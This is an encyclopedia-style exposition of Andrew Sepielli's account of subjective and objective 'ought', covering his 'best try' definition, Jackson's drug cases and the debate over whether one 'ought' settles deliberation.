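# Andrew Sepielli on subjective and objective "ought" and the guidance of action

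## Objective "ought", subjective "ought" and the best try

In moral philosophy, the word "ought" has an objective sense, which may depend on any fact about the world, and a family of subjective senses, which depend on what people believe, have evidence for or think likely. Suppose a pill would kill James, but he reasonably believes that it would cure his illness. One observer says that James ought not to take the pill, because it would kill him. Another says that he ought to take it, because he has good reason to expect a cure. Sepielli (2012), in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, assumes that both observers may be right, because the first uses the objective "ought" and the second a subjective one.

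On that assumption, James's observers are using the same word to answer different questions. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, and a deontologist, who thinks some acts wrong even when they produce the most welfare, instead give rival answers to the same question. Sepielli takes no side on whether "ought" expresses several concepts or a single concept with a blank that the context or the speaker's intention fills. Some philosophers reject the assumption and hold that there is one central "ought" to argue about.

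The University of Toronto's page on Andrew Sepielli lists him as a professor of philosophy at its Mississauga campus, with a law degree from Yale and a 2010 doctorate from Rutgers. His 2012 paper starts from the common claim that people who are uncertain cannot guide their actions by objective norms (general rules about what one objectively ought to do) and must turn to subjective ones. He accepts a restricted form of this claim but thinks nobody has properly explained why it is true, and he tries to begin doing so. The later handbook chapter, *Subjective and Objective Reasons* (2018), weighs his way of dividing up "ought" against the view that only one sense is worth debating.

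### The senses of "ought"

Some authors say that the objective "ought" may depend on anything except the agent's own beliefs and evidence, presumably because the subjective senses depend on those. Sepielli thinks this is a mistake. A shopkeeper ought not to say "We have none left" if that would be a lie, and whether it would be a lie depends on whether she believes it. So a belief can affect what she objectively ought to do. He also thinks a definition should not settle in advance which facts matter.

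Sepielli (2017) points out in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* that although any fact may be relevant to objective rightness, it does not follow that every fact is. A racist could not show that race bears on whether two people may marry just by observing that objective rightness is relative to all the facts.

What someone subjectively ought to do depends on beliefs, credences (degrees of belief, from 0 to 1), evidence or probabilities about whatever matters objectively. If utilitarians are right that only the utility of each option matters objectively, then what matters subjectively is how much utility the agent believes, or has evidence, that each option will produce. Because beliefs and evidence differ, each has its own "ought". Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Sepielli lists senses of "ought" relative to beliefs, reasonable beliefs, credences, evidence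 and objective probabilities, which are chances that exist regardless of what anyone thinks. There could be more senses, because philosophers disagree about whether objective probabilities are, for instance, long-run frequencies or propensities, and each account would add its own "ought".

In James's case several of these senses agree, because he reasonably believes in the cure. If he had kept that belief despite a clear warning from his doctor, they would have differed: he ought to take the pill relative to his beliefs, but ought not to take it relative to his evidence.

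James is wrong about an ordinary fact, but people can also be unsure how the facts bear on what they ought to do. Someone may know exactly what would follow from breaking a promise and still wonder whether it would be wrong. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty. An "ought" can be relative to one kind of belief and not the other. Under subjective utilitarianism, a person ought to do what she expects to produce the most utility, even if she begins to doubt utilitarianism. By contrast, theories about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right make what she ought to do depend on how confident she is in utilitarianism and its competitors.

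### Expressing uncertainty

Sepielli adds another sense of "ought" to Parfit's list, one he believes matters most when an uncertain person has to act. It depends on the difference between reporting a state of mind and expressing it. Someone who says "I believe that the shop is open" reports a belief, while someone who says "The shop is open" expresses the same belief with a sentence about the shop.

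Someone with a credence of .6 that the shop is open can report it by saying "I have a credence of .6 that the shop is open", but that sentence doesn't express the credence. "The objective probability is .6" doesn't express it either, because it expresses a full belief about objective probabilities. Similarly, "The evidence supports a credence of .6" expresses a full belief about evidence. Everyday sentences such as "Frank's probably already at the party" do express credences. Sepielli suspects that even someone who says "I'm not sure the bank is open on Saturdays" is usually expressing doubt about the bank in a misleading way, rather than describing her own mind.

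In 2012 Sepielli called the probability in such statements "minimal probability". He later adopted "epistemic probability", a term that Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss also use, though slightly differently. Some of these writers start with an independent idea of what an epistemic probability statement is and then offer a theory of its meaning, whereas Sepielli applies the label to whatever statements people fundamentally use to express their credences.

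Sepielli thinks that talk of epistemic probability need not bring in a strange new kind of fact. A person can express a belief in ostriches without committing herself to anything besides ostriches, so she should be able to express partial confidence in ostriches without any extra commitment either. He therefore explains what "probably" means partly through the mental state it expresses, an approach called expressivism. On this view, "There is a .8 probability of rain" clashes with "There is a .8 probability of no rain" because nobody can rationally hold both credences at once.

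This matters for how people reason about what to do. A traveller who is certain of her flight thinks that the plane will leave at 4 PM, that if it will leave at 4 PM she ought to be at the airport at 3 PM, and so that she'll be there at 3 PM. If she is fairly confident but unsure, then on Sepielli's proposal she thinks that the plane will *probably* leave at 4 PM, that if it will probably leave at 4 PM she ought to be at the airport at 3 PM, and so that she'll be there at 3 PM. The "ought" is now relative to epistemic probability, but her premise is still about the plane. If she reasoned instead from "I have a high credence that the plane will leave at 4 PM", a little doubt about the timetable would have made her premise about her own mind.

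In the handbook chapter, Sepielli gives the example of someone who is sure that stopping for coffee will make her late for a meeting. She asks what to do given that coffee will make her late, not given that she *believes* it will. Her beliefs matter to her decision only because, from her point of view, what she believes is true. Considered merely as facts about her psychology, they would be no more relevant to her planning than her neighbour's beliefs. The same should hold of partial belief. Sepielli allows that people can reason from facts about their own credences, but he regards this as a derivative and rather self-alienated way to deliberate.

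This argument seems strong, and it does not depend on the expressivist theory of "probably". But a speaker who states an epistemic probability expresses her own credences, even when she is talking about somebody else's choice. So an observer who knows that the pill is lethal will say that it is almost certain to kill James, and therefore that in this sense too he ought not to take it. If she says instead that James ought to take the pill, she must have his beliefs or evidence in mind.

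### The best try

The subjective senses of "ought" depend on beliefs, credences, evidence or probabilities about whatever matters objectively. This description is too vague to define "ought", because what is subjectively *forbidden* and what one has less subjective reason to do depend on the same things.

Decision theory suggests a more exact definition: a person subjectively ought to do the action with the highest expected objective value. This is the sum of the values the action might have, each multiplied by its probability. "Value" here means only the strength of the objective reasons for the action, so a promise can add to it as well as a good consequence. Sepielli finds it very plausible that people ought to choose this way, but he thinks this is a bad definition because it is too specific. Some people think one ought to be averse to risk, and others favour maximin, the rule of choosing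 the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They may be mistaken, but they have not misunderstood the word "ought", so its definition should not by itself make them wrong.

Sepielli defines what I subjectively ought to do as "the best try for me at doing what's objectively valuable". The word "best" separates "ought" from "forbidden". The idea of a best try doesn't determine how much weight to give to risk, so that question remains open.

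The definition refers to what is *valuable* rather than what is objectively *best*. Sepielli explains this choice with two actions. Action A has a .51 chance of a value of 100 and a .49 chance of a value of −1,000,000. Action B is certain to have a value of 99. The expected objective value of A is .51 × 100 + .49 × (−1,000,000) = −489,949.

| Way of comparing the actions | A | B | Favoured action |
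|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being objectively best | .51 | .49 | A |
| Expected objective value | −489,949 | 99 | B |
| Worst possible value | −1,000,000 | 99 | B |
| Best possible value | 100 | 99 | A |

An action is either the best one or not, so the best try at doing what is best could only be the action most likely to be best, which is A. A person would then subjectively have to run a 49 per cent risk of catastrophe for one extra unit of value. But value comes in degrees, so a good try at achieving it has to take account of the amounts. The best try at making money on the stock market, for example, is not to put everything into high-risk, high-return penny stocks. Sepielli says that a best try maximises some function of an action's possible values and their probabilities. He leaves the function open but thinks that every plausible candidate favours B. Someone who considered only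 the best possible outcome would still pick A, and the definition alone does not rule this out.

It is less clear that the definition leaves room for every view Sepielli wants to keep open. These include the view that one subjectively ought to do whatever is most likely to be what one objectively ought to do. But an action's chance of being best depends on the other options. If B's certain value rises from 99 to 101, A's chance of being best drops from .51 to zero, although nothing about A has changed. A function of only A's possible values and their probabilities could not produce that drop. So either the definition excludes this view, or the function must also take account of the other options. Excluding the view may not matter much, since it gives such a bad answer in the example.

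### Trying and doing

For Sepielli, someone who tries to do a thing and someone who simply does it both aim at doing it, but the person who tries is consciously uncertain of success. He therefore rejects the picture that a definition in terms of trying might suggest, in which people spend their lives merely trying to do things because success is almost never guaranteed.

Conscious uncertainty comes with a feeling of being unsure. Dispositional uncertainty need not be felt, and may show in what a person would admit if asked or in the bets she would refuse. Few people would stake their lives on a door knob staying attached in order to win a chocolate chip, yet they take door knobs for granted and turn them all day without feeling any doubt. In other cases, a person thinks about the matter and feels certain. In Sepielli's example from the handbook chapter, someone running through the day's plans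 thinks that the bus leaves at 4:45, so he ought to leave for the stop at 4:15. If asked whether the bus is completely certain to leave on time, he would say no, but he can still act on an objective "ought" when he sets off. Similarly, people don't say their mother's name by picking the most likely candidate and hoping it is right.

A person therefore needs a subjective "ought" only when she is consciously uncertain what she objectively ought to do. Why such uncertainty cannot guide her by itself is a separate question.

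People also describe others as trying when those others would not describe themselves that way. Sepielli imagines James at a carnival game, consciously certain that he will win, although the game is very hard. Onlookers may say that James is trying, even though he does not think of himself as trying. If the public evidence suggests that the surest way to win is to bounce the ball off the side wall, then bouncing it is a good try relative to the evidence. If James believes that the ball has no bounce, throwing it straight at the hole is a good try relative to his credences. Each sense of "try" yields a matching sense of "ought", and the "ought" for an agent deciding under conscious uncertainty is relative to epistemic probability. Sepielli later adds the demanding condition that an action is such an agent's best try only if the agent is sure that it is. This condition can hardly apply to the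 onlookers' sense, in which a throw may be a good try whatever James thinks about it.

Mason (2017), in *Do the Right Thing*, reaches a similar definition by arguing against the view that people subjectively ought to do whatever they believe is morally best. She argues that beliefs alone cannot explain why someone should seek more information or stay alert to the chance that her beliefs are wrong, and that explaining this requires a goal. She concludes that our subjective obligation is to "try to do well by morality", much as a parent tries to be a good parent by adjusting after mistakes, taking advice and looking for information when it seems worth the trouble. Mason thinks that she and Sepielli reach the same conclusion, but their notions of trying differ. For her, an agent who is trying must know that she has the goal, but she need not consciously pursue it at any given moment or feel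 any doubt, so a parent who feels sure of every step can still be trying. Her obligation also applies over a lifetime, whereas Sepielli's definition picks out an action on a particular occasion.

### Rival definitions

The best-known alternative also explains the subjective in terms of the objective, but it uses a counterfactual. Mark Schroeder, Jonathan Way and Parfit defend versions of the view that a subjective reason is something the agent believes that would be an objective reason if it were true. James believes that the pill will cure him. If this were true, it would be an objective reason to take the pill, so he has a subjective reason to take it. The best-try definition, taken relative to his beliefs, gives the same result. The two approaches differ when the agent has no firm belief, because Sepielli's definition uses all the possible values of an action and their probabilities, while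 the counterfactual analysis needs some single thing that the agent believes.

Wodak (2017), in *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?*, illustrates the trouble this causes. Carla knows that she will die painlessly unless she takes a purple pill. She has a .5 credence that it will cure her and a .5 credence that it will kill her painfully. In fact it will kill her. Intuitively, she has a subjective reason to take the pill but no objective reason. The natural candidate for the subjective reason, "There is a .5 chance that the pill will cure her", fails if it is true, because the counterfactual analysis then makes it an objective reason as well, and she has none. "The pill will cure her" would be an objective reason if it were true, but Carla does not believe it. Relaxing the analysis so that any positive credence is enough would give people subjective reasons to do almost anything.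 It would also make Carla's reason that the pill *will* cure her, when she thinks only that it might.

The best-try definition handles Carla's case better. She will certainly die without the pill and has an even chance of living with it, so taking it is her best try unless the risk of pain outweighs that chance.

Wodak's other main case is harder for every account to handle. Emiliano must name one true philosophical theory in an exam, and he cares about giving a true answer. A reliable friend has told him that error theory, the theory that there are no objective reasons, is true. He writes "error theory", and he seems to have a subjective reason to. But if error theory were true, there would be no objective reason to write anything, so the counterfactual analysis fails. Wodak does not use the case against Sepielli here, but it looks awkward for Sepielli too. In every possibility where Emiliano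 has objective reasons, error theory is false and his answer is wrong, so it is hard to see how writing it could be his best try at doing what he has objective reason to do.

Other philosophers have tried to repair or replace the counterfactual approach. Daniel Whiting (2014), in *Keep Things in Perspective*, objects that a prominent account of subjective reasons makes what is rational depend on matters outside the agent's perspective. He proposes his own account, but Wodak argues that it also has trouble with the cases of Carla and Emiliano. Schroeder (2018), in *Getting Perspective on Objective Reasons*, accepts that objective reasons are less objective than philosophers have assumed. According to Wodak, Schroeder replies that Carla's .5 credence just is a belief that the pill is .5 likely to cure her, and that from some perspectives this belief is true and is an objective reason. Like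 Sepielli, the reply relies on expressivism about probability statements, but it gives up much of the objectivity of objective reasons.

In *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Reasons*, Wodak (2019) criticizes Sepielli's own definition. One objection concerns attitudes. In a fictional example, Fitz admires the logician Kurt Gödel for his theorems, then learns that Gödel stole them. Fitz had a subjective reason to admire him, but it is unclear what *trying* to admire someone would be. Wodak grants that this objection is not decisive. Since Sepielli's subject is the guidance of action, he could answer that admiration needs a separate account, but his definition would then be less general than a full theory of subjective reasons should be.

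The deeper objection is that a try does not count in favour of anything. Wodak compares objective reasons to touchdowns and subjective reasons, as Sepielli understands them, to failed attempts to score, which earn no points. If that is right, subjective normativity is not really normative. Wodak only sketches an alternative, which explains subjective reasons for action indirectly, through objective reasons for belief. A reliable method of forming beliefs can produce a false one, and the objective reasons for using the method then indirectly support holding that belief and acting on it.

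Wodak concedes that the touchdown objection should persuade only those who think objective and subjective reasons are both real ways of favouring an action. The comparison is also a little unfair, since a best try need not fail. Sepielli introduced the notion of a best try for someone who must choose without knowing which option has the most objective value. A team in that position has to decide which play to run, because it cannot simply decide to score, and some plays are better tries than others before anyone knows how they will turn out.

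## Why uncertainty about objective reasons cannot guide action

A millionaire offers to give $1,000 to whatever cause a woman chooses. If she is certain that she has most objective reason to choose Oxfam, she can simply act on that belief. Sepielli thinks it would be "downright weird" for her to ask what she subjectively ought to do given that certainty.

Suppose instead that she is torn between two views of her reasons. On one, her reasons to choose Oxfam are very strong, those to choose Greenpeace slightly weaker, and those to choose PlanUSA much weaker. On the other, her reasons to choose Oxfam are very weak, those to choose Greenpeace stronger, and those to choose PlanUSA much stronger. Sepielli says that this uncertainty cannot guide her choice directly, and that she must first reach a conclusion about what she subjectively ought to do. He wants to explain why a full belief about objective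 reasons can guide an action when partial beliefs about the same reasons cannot.

Her credences don't settle whether she should choose the charity most likely to be objectively best or the one with the highest expected objective value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the strengths of her reasons for Oxfam, Greenpeace and PlanUSA are 10, 9 and 3 on the first view and 1, 5 and 9 on the second, and her credence in the first view is .6. Oxfam is then the most likely to be objectively best. But Greenpeace has the highest expected objective value, at 7.4 against 6.4 for Oxfam and 5.4 for PlanUSA, even though neither view ranks it first.

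Sepielli restricts this claim to conscious uncertainty because, on his account, only someone who feels unsure has to think in terms of a best try. A donor who would refuse to bet her life on Oxfam's merits can simply choose Oxfam, as long as she feels no doubt when she chooses.

### Doubt as a warning

Some philosophers and psychologists think that certain feelings carry information about how well one's own mind is working, and conscious uncertainty might be one of them. The donor's uncertainty would then be a sign that she will probably act irrationally if she acts on her divided credences without first working out how to handle them. This would naturally explain why doubt makes people stop and think.

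Sepielli agrees that doubt can be a warning but denies that it is only a warning, because people can ignore warnings. Suppose a student concludes that the answer to an exam question is "William Lyon Mackenzie King" and then feels that she has misremembered. If she discovers that someone slipped her a drug that causes this feeling, she can ignore it and write the answer she believes. But if she is utterly uncertain what the answer is, learning that a drug caused her uncertainty brings her no closer to writing one. The warning theory could explain why people seldom guide their actions while consciously uncertain, but Sepielli thinks they never can.

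He adds that the theory leaves out half of what doubt feels like. No one action seems to an uncertain person like the thing to do, so she feels no push forward for a warning to hold back. A warning could also take any form, such as a pain or a taste of bubble gum, just as a driver could rely on a fuel gauge that read "empty" when the tank was full if she remembered that it worked backwards. But Sepielli thinks the particular feeling of being unsure explains the trouble.

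The exam example shows that doubting an answer differs from having none. But a student who is utterly uncertain is an extreme case. A student who is 60 per cent confident of an answer has something to write down, and the example doesn't rule out her uncertainty guiding her in writing it.

### Guidance from inside the agent

A more popular explanation is that objective norms refer to things outside the agent's grasp. In a 1991 article on consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results, the philosopher Frank Jackson wrote that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind". The fact that an action would have the best results is not present in this way. On this explanation, an uncertain person needs a norm about something within her reach, such as her beliefs or evidence.

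Sepielli objects that someone who is certain about an action's results is no more in touch with them than someone who is uncertain. A consequentialist who is sure that an action will have the best results can conclude that she ought to do it, and then do it, even if she is mistaken. She does not need a norm about her own mind. If being out of touch with the facts prevented guidance, she could not be guided either. Sepielli concludes that the problem comes from "a divided mind" and not from "a bad connection between mind and world".

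This objection to the explanation as stated is convincing, though Mason suggested to Sepielli that Jackson's remark can be read in other ways. Sepielli answers that he cares more about whether the idea is in circulation than about whether Jackson holds it.

He also suggests how people come to accept it. A utilitarian who doesn't know which action will produce the most utility might first turn to a norm about objective probabilities. But she may not believe in such probabilities or know what they are, and they may not match her credences. Sepielli imagines a factory that makes cubical boxes with sides of up to one metre. If the next box has a surface area above three square metres, someone will roll a six-sided die, and if it is below three, a twenty-sided one. There are reasons to think that the objective probability of rolling a four is either 1/6 or 1/20, and that nothing more can be said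 about it. Nobody's credence could have that either-or form, although a credence could be vague.

Sepielli argues that an uncertain agent can still be guided by norms relative to what the 2012 paper calls "minimal probability", the kind expressed by "The plane will probably leave at 4 PM". He thinks these norms are overlooked by anyone who concludes that only norms about credences or evidence are left, and that those work because they concern something inside the agent. A doctor who is unsure what a pill will do can follow norms of minimal probability while still thinking about her patient, just as the traveller kept thinking about her plane. Sepielli notes that the doctor could learn about her own beliefs from a brain scan, but that this would seem offensively beside the point while a patient's life was at stake.

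Blumberg and Fritz (2024), in *Action Guidance, Accessibility, and Subjective Permission*, argue that people do not always have access even to what they are subjectively permitted to do. If they are right, guaranteed access cannot be what makes subjective norms good guides. This supports Sepielli's rejection of the "inside" explanation, but also suggests that turning to a subjective norm will not always help someone who is stuck.

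### Jackson's drug cases

Jackson's article also contains two medical cases that philosophers often use to show the need for subjective norms. In the first, a physician, Jill, must treat John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

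In the second case, only two drugs have any chance of curing the patient. Drug X has a 90 per cent chance of curing him and a 10 per cent chance of killing him. Drug Y has a 50 per cent chance of curing him and no bad side effects.

Jackson argues against a proposal he attributes to Peter Railton, in which an agent aims at the action that would in fact have the best consequences and does whatever the evidence suggests is most likely to be that action. Drug A has no chance of being the best choice in the first case, so Jill would have to prescribe B or C. In the second case she would prescribe X. Yet a conscientious doctor would prescribe A in the first case and Y in the second. Jackson concludes that an uncertain agent needs a subjective norm.

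Illustrative values make the second case clearer. Let a cure be worth 100, an uncured complaint 80 and death −10,000, and suppose that the effects of the two drugs are independent. X does at least as well as Y unless it would kill the patient, so the probability of that is .9. Y does at least as well as X if X would kill him or if both drugs would cure him, which has a probability of .1 + (.9 × .5) = .55. X is therefore more likely to be objectively best. The expected objective values favour Y:

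- Drug X: .9 × 100 + .1 × (−10,000) = −910
- Drug Y: .5 × 100 + .5 × 80 = 90

The exact figures matter little. X carries a .1 chance of death instead of a cure, and Y a .5 chance of leaving the complaint uncured. X therefore has the higher expected value only if, compared with being cured, dying is less than five times as great a loss as keeping a minor skin complaint.

Sepielli set out to explain why guidance is impossible, and someone could object that the cases show only that Railton's proposal would guide Jill badly. Sepielli thinks bad guidance is harder to separate from no guidance than it looks. On his view, a conscious mental state guides an action only if it makes the action intelligible to the agent, which it can do only if the action is right relative to that state. If a voter is sure that she ought to vote for Warren, and this belief somehow causes her to vote for Brown, the belief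 has not guided her vote. Similarly, if prescribing X is wrong relative to Jill's credences, those credences cannot guide her in prescribing it.

Even so, he doubts that the cases count against objective norms in general. They count against doing what one *probably objectively ought* to do. This way of choosing ignores how good or bad each outcome would be, and Jill can think about that without using a subjective norm. If she believes in a form of consequentialism that measures the strength of her objective reasons, Sepielli sees at least three options for her in the second case:

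1. She prescribes Y on the basis of her divided credences about the values of X and Y, without forming any further judgment.
2. She comes to believe that Y has the highest expected objective value, and acts on that belief.
3. She comes to believe that prescribing Y is her best try at doing what is objectively valuable, and acts on that belief.

Each option leads her to the conscientious choice, but Sepielli does not think any of them removes the need for subjective norms. Believing that Y is her best try is the same as believing that she subjectively ought to prescribe it, because that is how he defines the subjective "ought".

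If someone who is uncertain about her objective reasons acts on her belief about expected value, that full belief guides her, not her uncertainty. The belief is generally not enough to guide her, because she can still sensibly wonder whether to maximize expected value or be more cautious. The importance of what she has most reason to do isn't open to sensible doubt in the same way. Sepielli allows that beliefs about expected value can guide people in some settings where the question of whether to be more cautious doesn't come up.

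The remaining possibility is that Jill acts directly on her divided credences. Jackson's cases don't rule this out, so Sepielli needs his own argument against it.

### The argument from divided feeling

His argument relies on what he calls the "multidirectional" feeling of conscious uncertainty. It can be set out as follows:

1. Conscious uncertainty about what one has objective reason to do feels multidirectional: it points towards more than one action.
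2. When someone's conscious judgments about her options feel multidirectional, each action feels unintelligible, because it seems to make no more sense than the others.
3. If an action feels unintelligible to the agent, it is unintelligible from her point of view.
4. Nobody can guide an action that is unintelligible from her own point of view.
5. Therefore, nobody can guide an action with conscious uncertainty about what she has objective reason to do.

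An action is intelligible in this sense if the agent can explain it in a way that helps her understand it as *her* action. She could explain it by her nerves, her upbringing or an unconscious conflict, but an onlooker could give the same explanations, and they would not help her see why she is doing it. A judgment about what she subjectively ought to do can help, because it favours one action. Sepielli does not claim that a mental state must feel as if it favours one action, or feel like anything at all, in order to guide action.

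Sepielli needs to distinguish making an action intelligible from making it rational. Suppose the correct theory of rationality requires people to maximise expected objective value. Jill's credences then make it rational for her to prescribe Y, even if she has never heard of the theory. But she can't see from them alone why Y is the drug to prescribe. Similarly, Sepielli argues, if utilitarianism is true and morality is a requirement of reason, then believing that an action maximises utility makes the action rational even for someone who rejects utilitarianism, but doesn't make it intelligible to her. So he thinks Jill cannot act directly on her divided credences, even when they make Y the rational choice.

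Sepielli spends only a few pages on this argument, which he calls the beginnings of an explanation, and refers readers to his unpublished work for the rest. Other philosophers have written little about it. In September 2025, PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for the 2012 paper listed nine works, four of them by Sepielli, and there was no mention of a reply to this argument in the abstracts there.

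### How strong are the premises?

Premise 1 is close to being true by definition, since Sepielli defines conscious uncertainty partly by this feeling. But he describes the feeling differently in *Should You Look Before You Leap?* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2014), where he calls it "a feeling of directionlessness". He can simply play an A7 chord on a guitar, but he can only try to play one on a banjo, whose strings he is consciously unsure about. Feeling drawn towards several charities is different from feeling drawn towards none. Doubt also comes in degrees. A donor who is 95 per cent confident in Oxfam may be aware of her doubt and still feel strongly drawn to Oxfam. If her feeling doesn't count as multidirectional, some conscious uncertainty lacks the feeling. If it does, premise 2 is hard to believe in her case, because choosing Oxfam would surely make more sense to her than choosing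 something else.

Jill's second case also challenges premise 2. When she compares a one-in-ten chance of death with a minor skin complaint, prescribing Y may immediately make sense to her. Sepielli could say that she has already judged, without putting it into words, that Y is her best try. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he similarly suggests that a person who takes a "leap of faith" between moral theories probably accepts some rule for handling the uncertainty without having considered the alternatives. But if every action that makes sense to an uncertain person is taken as proof of a hidden judgment, no experience could count against the premise.

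In his handbook chapter, Sepielli imagines being Jill in the first case. He asks what to do and gets no answer. Then he asks what to do given that this is unclear, gets the answer "Prescribe A", and acts. Other people may not notice two steps, and one person's introspection is weak evidence about what is possible for everyone.

A referee objected that an action can be intelligible without feeling intelligible. Sepielli agrees, but in Premise 3 he claims only that an action that feels *un*intelligible *is* unintelligible from the agent's point of view. He compares this to vision, where having a yellow quality is enough for an experience to represent something as yellow. But such an experience doesn't make anything yellow, so the comparison supports only the weaker claim that the action *seems* unintelligible. Sepielli closes this gap by including the link between feeling unintelligible and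 being unintelligible in what he means by intelligibility from the agent's point of view.

That makes premise 3 safe, but it makes the argument depend more on premise 4. A drug might make every action feel equally senseless to a donor who still firmly believes in giving to Oxfam. If she learns about the drug, it seems she could ignore the feeling and act on her belief, much as Sepielli's exam student ignores her drug-induced doubt. On his definitions, however, her choice would be unintelligible from her point of view, and so unguided. He could reply that a drug this powerful would also remove her conscious certainty. Even then, it is not obvious that her belief would stop guiding her.

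Cases in which people pick among options that seem equally good also raise a difficulty for premise 4. Mason compares following an instruction to do what one thinks morally best with following an instruction to pick the lottery numbers one thinks most likely to win. Any numbers will do, and a person who just picks some has followed the instruction in a weak sense. The example suggests that someone can be guided in doing something that makes no more sense to her than the alternatives. It doesn't show that an objective norm can guide an uncertain person, because the instruction is subjective.

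Sepielli's 2014 essay suggests an answer. He says that actions are unguided only relative to particular alternatives. A doctor who is unsure whether to prescribe a medicine to a child or treat the child without it may have no guidance between those two options, but she is certain that she shouldn't give the child turpentine. Similarly, a lottery player's choice of numbers could be guided relative to not playing but unguided relative to other numbers. This plausible refinement makes the conclusion of the 2012 argument less dramatic, because an uncertain person's beliefs about her objective reasons can still guide her away from many actions, even when they cannot guide her choice among the rest.

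How much the argument proves also depends on what guidance is. Fox (2019) observes in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* that people who argue from guidance must choose between a demanding notion of it and a modest one. A demanding notion makes it easier to show that a view rules guidance out, but opponents may reject the notion itself. A modest notion is harder to reject, but it also makes it harder to show that the view rules guidance out. Fox is discussing arguments against the view that what people ought to do depends on all the facts. Sepielli is not arguing against that view here, but his notion of guidance is demanding, and someone who thinks that Jill can act directly on her credences has little reason to accept it.

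Fox's own notion is roughly that a theory guides someone when she does what it recommends because she correctly recognises that it recommends this. Setting aside the requirement that she be correct, this suggests a simpler explanation of Sepielli's starting point. The uncertain donor can't follow the norm "choose the cause with the strongest claim" because she has no answer to the question of which cause that is. A donor who takes Oxfam's claim for granted does have an answer, even if she wouldn't bet her life on it. This explanation accounts for the restriction to conscious uncertainty without relying on how uncertainty feels. The feeling of being pulled in several directions might be a common effect of having no answer, rather than the reason guidance fails.

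Another referee argued that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions as a person does but has no experiences, would need guidance when uncertain but would have no use for an "ought" defined in terms of feelings. Sepielli's subjective "ought" therefore could not be the one that guides action under uncertainty. Sepielli replies that the zombie is like a person who takes something for granted, since both have uncertainty that is not conscious. If the zombie's uncertainty causes it to act, he would say that the uncertainty guides it. He thinks that denying this would mean denying guidance to almost everyone, because hardly anyone is utterly certain of any norm in the dispositional sense.

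This reply seems to concede too much. A zombie could hesitate over the choice of charity, go back and forth between the two rankings and ask for advice, just as the uncertain donor does. If each then picked Oxfam without settling the question, Sepielli would have to say that uncertainty guided the zombie but not the donor. If what matters is whether they have an answer to act on, both are in the same position.

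Tarsney questions the value of guidance in Sepielli's sense. In *Metanormative Regress*, he asks why not feeling directionless should make it permissible to act on a norm without considering that it might be mistaken. Sepielli had already raised a similar problem. He imagines a doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child, then gains confidence from a swig of coffee or a few bars of "Eye of the Tiger" and writes the prescription. She no longer has to act against her doubts, but the child is in as much danger as before. Sepielli concedes that losing the feeling of doubt solves only the psychological problem of how people can act without a leap of faith, and leaves the moral problem of how to avoid recklessness. Tarsney's objection concerns what it is rational to do, so it does not count against Sepielli's claim about which mental states can guide an action.

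## Is there a single "ought" that settles what to do?

Sepielli's account of guidance assumes that "ought" has separate objective and subjective senses. In his 2018 chapter, he considers whether "ought" should be divided this way, and he opens with an example from American football. When professional teams took turns choosing new players in the 2000 draft, they picked 198 others, including six quarterbacks, before Tom Brady. The San Francisco 49ers took one of the six, Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game for them. Brady became one of the greatest quarterbacks in history. Should the 49ers have drafted Brady instead?

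Some people will say that of course the 49ers should have drafted Brady instead of Carmazzi. Others will disagree, because Carmazzi was the smart choice given what anyone could have known. A third group will say that the 49ers should have drafted Brady in one sense and were right to draft Carmazzi in another. Sepielli calls philosophers in this third group Dividers, and their main question is how the two senses relate. Debaters think there is one "ought" worth arguing about, and they disagree about whether it is objective or subjective.

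Examples like this may not be enough to make someone a Divider. *A Defense of the Objective/subjective Moral Ought Distinction* (2017) defends two moral senses of "ought", but concedes that a single sense can explain our reactions to simple cases in which someone does what she thinks best and it turns out badly. The argument for two senses therefore needs more sophisticated cases.

Sepielli lists Henry Sidgwick, A. C. Ewing, W. D. Ross, Parfit, Schroeder and Holly Smith as fellow Dividers. His Debaters include G. E. Moore, Judith Jarvis Thomson, Krister Bykvist and Errol Lord. Not everyone fits neatly into one group. Sepielli counts Ross as a Divider for a 1939 book, but Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, cites the same book as taking a side in the debate. Sepielli lists Mason as a Debater for a 2013 article, although her later account of trying is close to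 his own.

The debate also has more than two positions. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham (2021) tentatively defends the objective view, but also discusses "Ecumenism", the view that a single kind of wrongness depends on both the agent's beliefs or evidence and the other facts. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, Zimmerman (2006) argues that obligation concerns maximizing expected value. He admits that this may leave no very helpful answer to someone who asks what she ought to do when she doesn't know what she ought to do.

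A philosopher can be a Divider or a Debater for different reasons:

- **Conceptual:** a Divider thinks that "ought" has more than one sense, while a Debater thinks it has one.
- **Metaphysical:** a Divider thinks that objective and subjective reasons both exist, while a Debater denies that one kind does.
- **Practical:** a Debater may accept both kinds but think that questions about reasons as such matter more. A Divider may doubt that subjective reasons exist and still find them a fiction worth theorizing about.

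It is also possible to be a Divider about "ought" and a Debater about obligation.

### One question in deliberation

The Debaters' best argument starts from the question a person asks when deciding, "What ought I to do?", to which she needs an answer she can act on. Kiesewetter points out that it is irrational not to intend what one believes one ought to do. A doctor can consistently believe that she ought to prescribe a drug relative to her evidence and ought not to relative to all the facts, but she cannot rationally intend both to prescribe it and not to. One "ought" must therefore settle her decision, however useful the others may be.

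Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, start from the same thought, citing John Broome, Kiesewetter, Lord, Graham and Zimmerman for it. Fox adds that drawing more distinctions will not help. A doctor who knows what she objectively ought to do and what she subjectively ought to do still needs to know what she ought to do all things considered. If someone divides that "ought" into two senses, the same question arises again.

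Objectivists think that the "ought" that settles what to do depends on all the facts, while perspectivists think that it depends on the agent's epistemic position, such as her evidence or knowledge. Kiesewetter argues for perspectivism from Jackson's first case. Drug A will relieve John's skin complaint, and one of B and C will cure him while the other will kill him, but his doctor, Jill, can't tell which. She knows that she objectively ought not to prescribe A. If she is an objectivist and intends to do what she thinks she ought to do, she must intend not to prescribe A. She then has to accept a 50 per cent risk of killing John for a 50 per cent chance of curing a minor complaint.

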